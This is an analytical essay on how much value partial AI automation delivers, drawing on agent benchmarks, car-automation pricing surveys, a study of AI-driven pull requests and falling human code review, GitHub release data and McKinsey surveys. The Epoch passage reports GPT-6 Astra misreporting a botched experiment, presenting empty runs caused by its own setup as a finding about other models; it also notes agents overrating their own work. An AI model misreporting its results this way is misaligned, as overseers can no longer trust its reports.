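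METR's tasks cannot test 99 percent reliability directly, so its estimates at that level are extrapolations. Even the 50 percent time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 had a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Task length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer.

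An average success rate also does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of questions on a financial and business analysis test correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, that would mean 91 percent accuracy per attempt, and errors could occur on any question. If the model instead always got the same 62.5 percent right and always failed on the rest, a firm that could recognise the questions it gets right could stop checking those answers.

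### Whether general models will absorb the tail

Some people expect general AI models to handle rare cases without engineers having to prepare for each kind. A good argument for this is that a case that is rare for one company may be common in the world as a whole. A small lender might see a particular form of alimony once a year, but a model trained on a large share of the world's text has processed thousands of descriptions of it. The lender then benefits from examples it could never have collected itself.

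The rise in the Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for this view, because general models improved across many unrelated kinds of work within about a year. More surprisingly, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, ahead of most systems built specifically to control robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Its predecessor had scored 27.6 percent. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who had early access to the model, describes asking it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games on the first try. Mollick calls such models almost as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important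 gaps. His examples are demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how often the model fails.

Results from ordinary office work are less encouraging. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly. The best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a finding about the models, and a reader who saw only the conclusion would probably have believed it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two that led Epoch's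 index of general capability.

More intelligence may not fix these failures. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits a gap in the argument from experience. A model can learn about alimony from the world's text, but it can only learn an office's unwritten preferences if somebody explains them or gives it past work to learn from.

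The successful cases also involved substantial engineering. Sumner built workflows around his agents, and the Center for AI Safety added a critic that made each agent revise its work, because agents tended to overrate their own results. This engineering takes less work than writing a rule for every exception, since the same reviewing loop can catch many kinds of mistakes. General models do seem to be handling more of the rare cases in well-specified work. The evidence that they can detect their own failures is much weaker, and unless they can, a firm can't safely stop reading their output.

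The need to check a model's work is less of a problem when checking is quick. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. A model that succeeds only most of the time would be useless for approving mortgages without human review, but a person can often see within seconds that a chart is wrong and ask for another.

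## Surveys, prices and output data on the gains from partial automation

Wentworth guessed that a self-driving car that needed rescuing on one trip in 100 would have less than 10 percent of the value of one that never did. Researchers can test this guess by looking at what people pay, or say they would pay, for cars that do part of the driving. For office work, they can compare how much AI speeds up one step with how much more work gets finished.

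### What car buyers say they would pay

For *Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?* (2017), Daziano, Sarrias and Leard asked 1,260 members of an American online panel to choose between hypothetical cars that differed in price, energy efficiency and automation. They estimated from these choices that the average household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation. Some respondents would pay nothing for full automation, and others more than $10,000.

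The $3,500 is 71 percent of the value of full automation, far more than Wentworth guessed, but it may not measure the value of partial automation. Canadian Auto Dealer's *Consumers willing to pay more for AV tech* describes it as the price of crash avoidance, which makes a car safer without doing the driving. Bansal, Kockelman and Singh (2016) asked 347 residents of Austin, Texas, about a car that drives itself but may need the driver to take over. They would pay an average of $3,300 to add this to their current car and $7,253 to add full automation, a ratio of 45 percent.

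The amounts for full automation also look too low. Suppose a car that needs no driver frees an hour of commuting on 250 days a year, and the owner values each hour at $15. The freed time is worth $3,750 a year, so it would be worth $4,900 after about 16 months. Over ten years it would be worth $37,500, and $3,500 is about 9 percent of that, just within Wentworth's guess. If an hour in the back seat is worth half as much as an hour at home, the share rises to about 19 percent.

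Few respondents can have ridden in a driverless car by then, so they had to imagine what they were pricing. They may have doubted that it would work, or not thought of sleeping on the way to the office. The ratio depends so heavily on the value of full automation that these experiments can't settle whether Wentworth was right.

### What drivers pay for assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is closer to the car Wentworth had in mind. It steers, brakes and follows a route on most roads, but the driver has to watch throughout. In early 2026 it cost $99 a month in the United States. Tesla reported about 1.1 million active users at the end of 2025, equal to roughly 12 percent of the cars it had ever delivered. That count includes people who had bought the software outright. Ford charged about $50 a month for BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways.

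A Tesla subscriber pays $1,188 a year, or 32 percent of the $3,750 that the freed commute would be worth. These drivers evidently get something from a system that frees none of their time, perhaps because supervising the car is less tiring than driving it. Wentworth's argument about time leaves out this benefit. But if the 12 percent of owners who use the software all paid the monthly price and the rest valued it at nothing, its average value across all owners would be about $143 a year, or 4 percent of what the freed time would be worth. The true average is probably higher, since some owners would subscribe at a lower price.

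Tesla's sales are also an imperfect measure of what partial automation is worth. For years the company told customers that later updates would make their cars drive themselves, so people who bought the software outright were paying partly for the full automation they hoped to receive.

### What a household's price leaves out

Even an accurate estimate of what households would pay for a driverless car would leave out much of its value, because households don't pay their drivers. If a taxi is in service for 60 hours a week and its driver costs $20 an hour, removing the driver saves the taxi company $1,200 a week, enough to recover $4,900 in about four weeks. Driver assistance saves it no wages. Partial automation may therefore provide a substantial share of the value of full automation for a commuter, but almost none of it for a taxi company.

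An experiment about buying cars also leaves out most people who can't drive, including many blind people, who have little use for a car that needs a driver. It doesn't count effects on people other than the buyer either. A driverless car could collect a child from school and then drive a neighbour somewhere, but empty cars would add to traffic.

Passengers seem to care more about the fare than about the missing driver. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) reports a survey about robotaxis already in operation, in which about 66 percent of respondents were willing to commute by robotaxi daily. Only 36 percent would keep using them often if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary taxis, and 34 percent would not. Stated intentions are a rough guide to behaviour, but the answers suggest that much of the benefit reaches passengers through lower prices, which depend on saving the driver's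 wages.

### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes, usually for colleagues to review, and merging adds it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

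The company reached its target in the tenth month. Merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.31 times their level in early 2025. He and colleagues mainly counted the pull requests that developers wrote, merged or not. These rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer, a factor of 2.09.

AI probably caused only part of this increase. Developers started using AI tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after adoption with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at about 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods attribute some of AI's effect to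 general changes over time. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The extra pull requests seem to contain real work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request, which is little compared with an engineer's pay.

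Colleagues then had to review this code. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer, rather than a silent approval, fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

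Because the total grew so much, these percentages imply that about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. The number of reviews with written comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The doubling therefore depended on people checking a smaller share of the work. If the company had kept commenting on the same share of pull requests as before, its reviewers could have supported only about a third of the extra volume.

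Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software on GitHub. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may be due more to differences in who uses AI than to how reviewers treat AI's work. Among "fleet operators", apparently the heaviest users of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review.

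### From code to released software

A merged pull request is still not a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from their first use of an AI tool. They matched each with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks. The table gives the effects in weeks 21 to 30. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

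| Measure | Effect of autocomplete | Effect of agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Press reports often compare a 180 percent rise in coding activity, measured in commits, with a 30 percent rise in releases. The 180 percent combines the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. The 30 percent excludes agents that work alone, because Demirer and colleagues could not measure their effect on releases. Without those agents, the rise in commits is about 145 percent, still much larger than the rise in releases.

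To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ).

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and ρ measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. With these values, doubling one stage's output raises the next stage's output by 43 percent, and even unlimited input from the earlier stage raises it by only 59 percent. Five stages separate lines of code from releases, so in this model an infinite amount of code would increase releases by about 9 percent.

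The calculation gives only limited support to the idea that automating one step yields a small fraction of the total value, because it holds human effort fixed at every later stage. Developers who no longer write code could spend the time on testing and review, as in the focus mechanism that Gans and Goldfarb describe. Two parameters fitted to a handful of averages are also weak evidence about what would happen with unlimited code. Agents already do better than the model predicts for tools that only write code, because they also help with later stages.

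More app releases don't necessarily mean more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people have limited attention for new ones. App stores also don't include software that companies build for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

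### Lasting limits and slow adjustment

These results support Wentworth's claim only if exceptions are what slow the later stages. That is partly true of review. Most changes may be fine, but without a reliable way to flag the bad ones, a reviewer has to read them all, like the mortgage clerk. But finding users for an app has little to do with rare cases. A firm whose engineers write code faster than its customers want new features would have the same gap between commits and releases even if AI never made a mistake.

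Slow adjustment probably also explains some of the gap. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the effect of adopting AI grew from 1.51 times after three months to 1.99 times after nine, according to their month-by-month estimate. Demirer and colleagues stopped at 30 weeks. They attribute the growing effect of agents mainly to better models, whereas He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use. Neither explanation is well established. He and colleagues also tested a month with no major model release and found a jump in output as large as those after real releases.

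The best evidence for slow adjustment is that the company replaced much of its human review within months without an obvious fall in quality. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not become a larger share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If software can review code, human review was a bottleneck the company could remove, just as Sumner's tests removed much of the human review from the Bun port.

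But these measures would miss rare, expensive failures. Suppose one unreviewed change in 10,000 causes a $1 million outage. The expected loss would be $100 per change, about five times what the company spent on Claude Code per pull request, yet the revert rate would barely change. To find out whether the company saved labour or took on hidden risk, researchers would have to spend a year or more tracing serious faults back to the changes that caused them. He and colleagues had no data on incidents.

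### Profits

Company surveys cover results further from the code. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. The survey covered 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said theirs was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39 percent in *The state of AI in 2025* (2025).

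This looks like the pattern Wentworth would expect, with help on many tasks and little gain overall, but the survey question is too coarse to confirm it. A company whose gain grew from 1 to 4 percent of profit would answer yes in both years. The 40 percent figure covers only large organisations and the 37 percent figure covers organisations of all sizes, so together they don't show that the companies scaling up agents earned nothing from those agents. Competition may also force companies to pass savings on to customers, and many respondents may not know how AI affected their employer's profit.

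The answers about jobs are better evidence of how much labour was saved. Fourteen percent of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, compared with the 32 percent who had predicted this in 2025. Two-thirds reported little or no change. Firms may have used the time saved to do more work, or employees may have overestimated how much time they saved.

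About 6 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey said AI brought significant value and accounted for at least 5 percent of operating profit. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the idea that other firms are slow to adjust, although successful firms may find it easier to reorganise. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells advice on such reorganisations.

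### Strain on people who supervise AI

Partial automation burdens the people who check its work. Tinkoff and colleagues asked AI users whether AI had caused them problems such as mental fatigue, stress or feeling overwhelmed by the volume of its output. Among middle managers and staff without management duties, 47 percent reported at least one negative effect, compared with 31 percent of executives and senior managers. One explanation is that senior people receive work after somebody else has checked it. But the survey also counted worry about career prospects as a negative effect, and that has little to do with checking AI output.

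Researchers at Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about using and supervising AI, and described the results in Harvard Business Review in March 2026. About 14 percent of those who used AI at work reported mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than they could cope with. Workers who had to monitor AI closely reported more mental effort and information overload. People who used two or three AI tools at once reported higher productivity than those who used one or those who used more than three.

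People's own estimates of their productivity can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Some workers may also have turned to a fourth tool because they were already overloaded, so the survey doesn't establish that three is the most a person can supervise.
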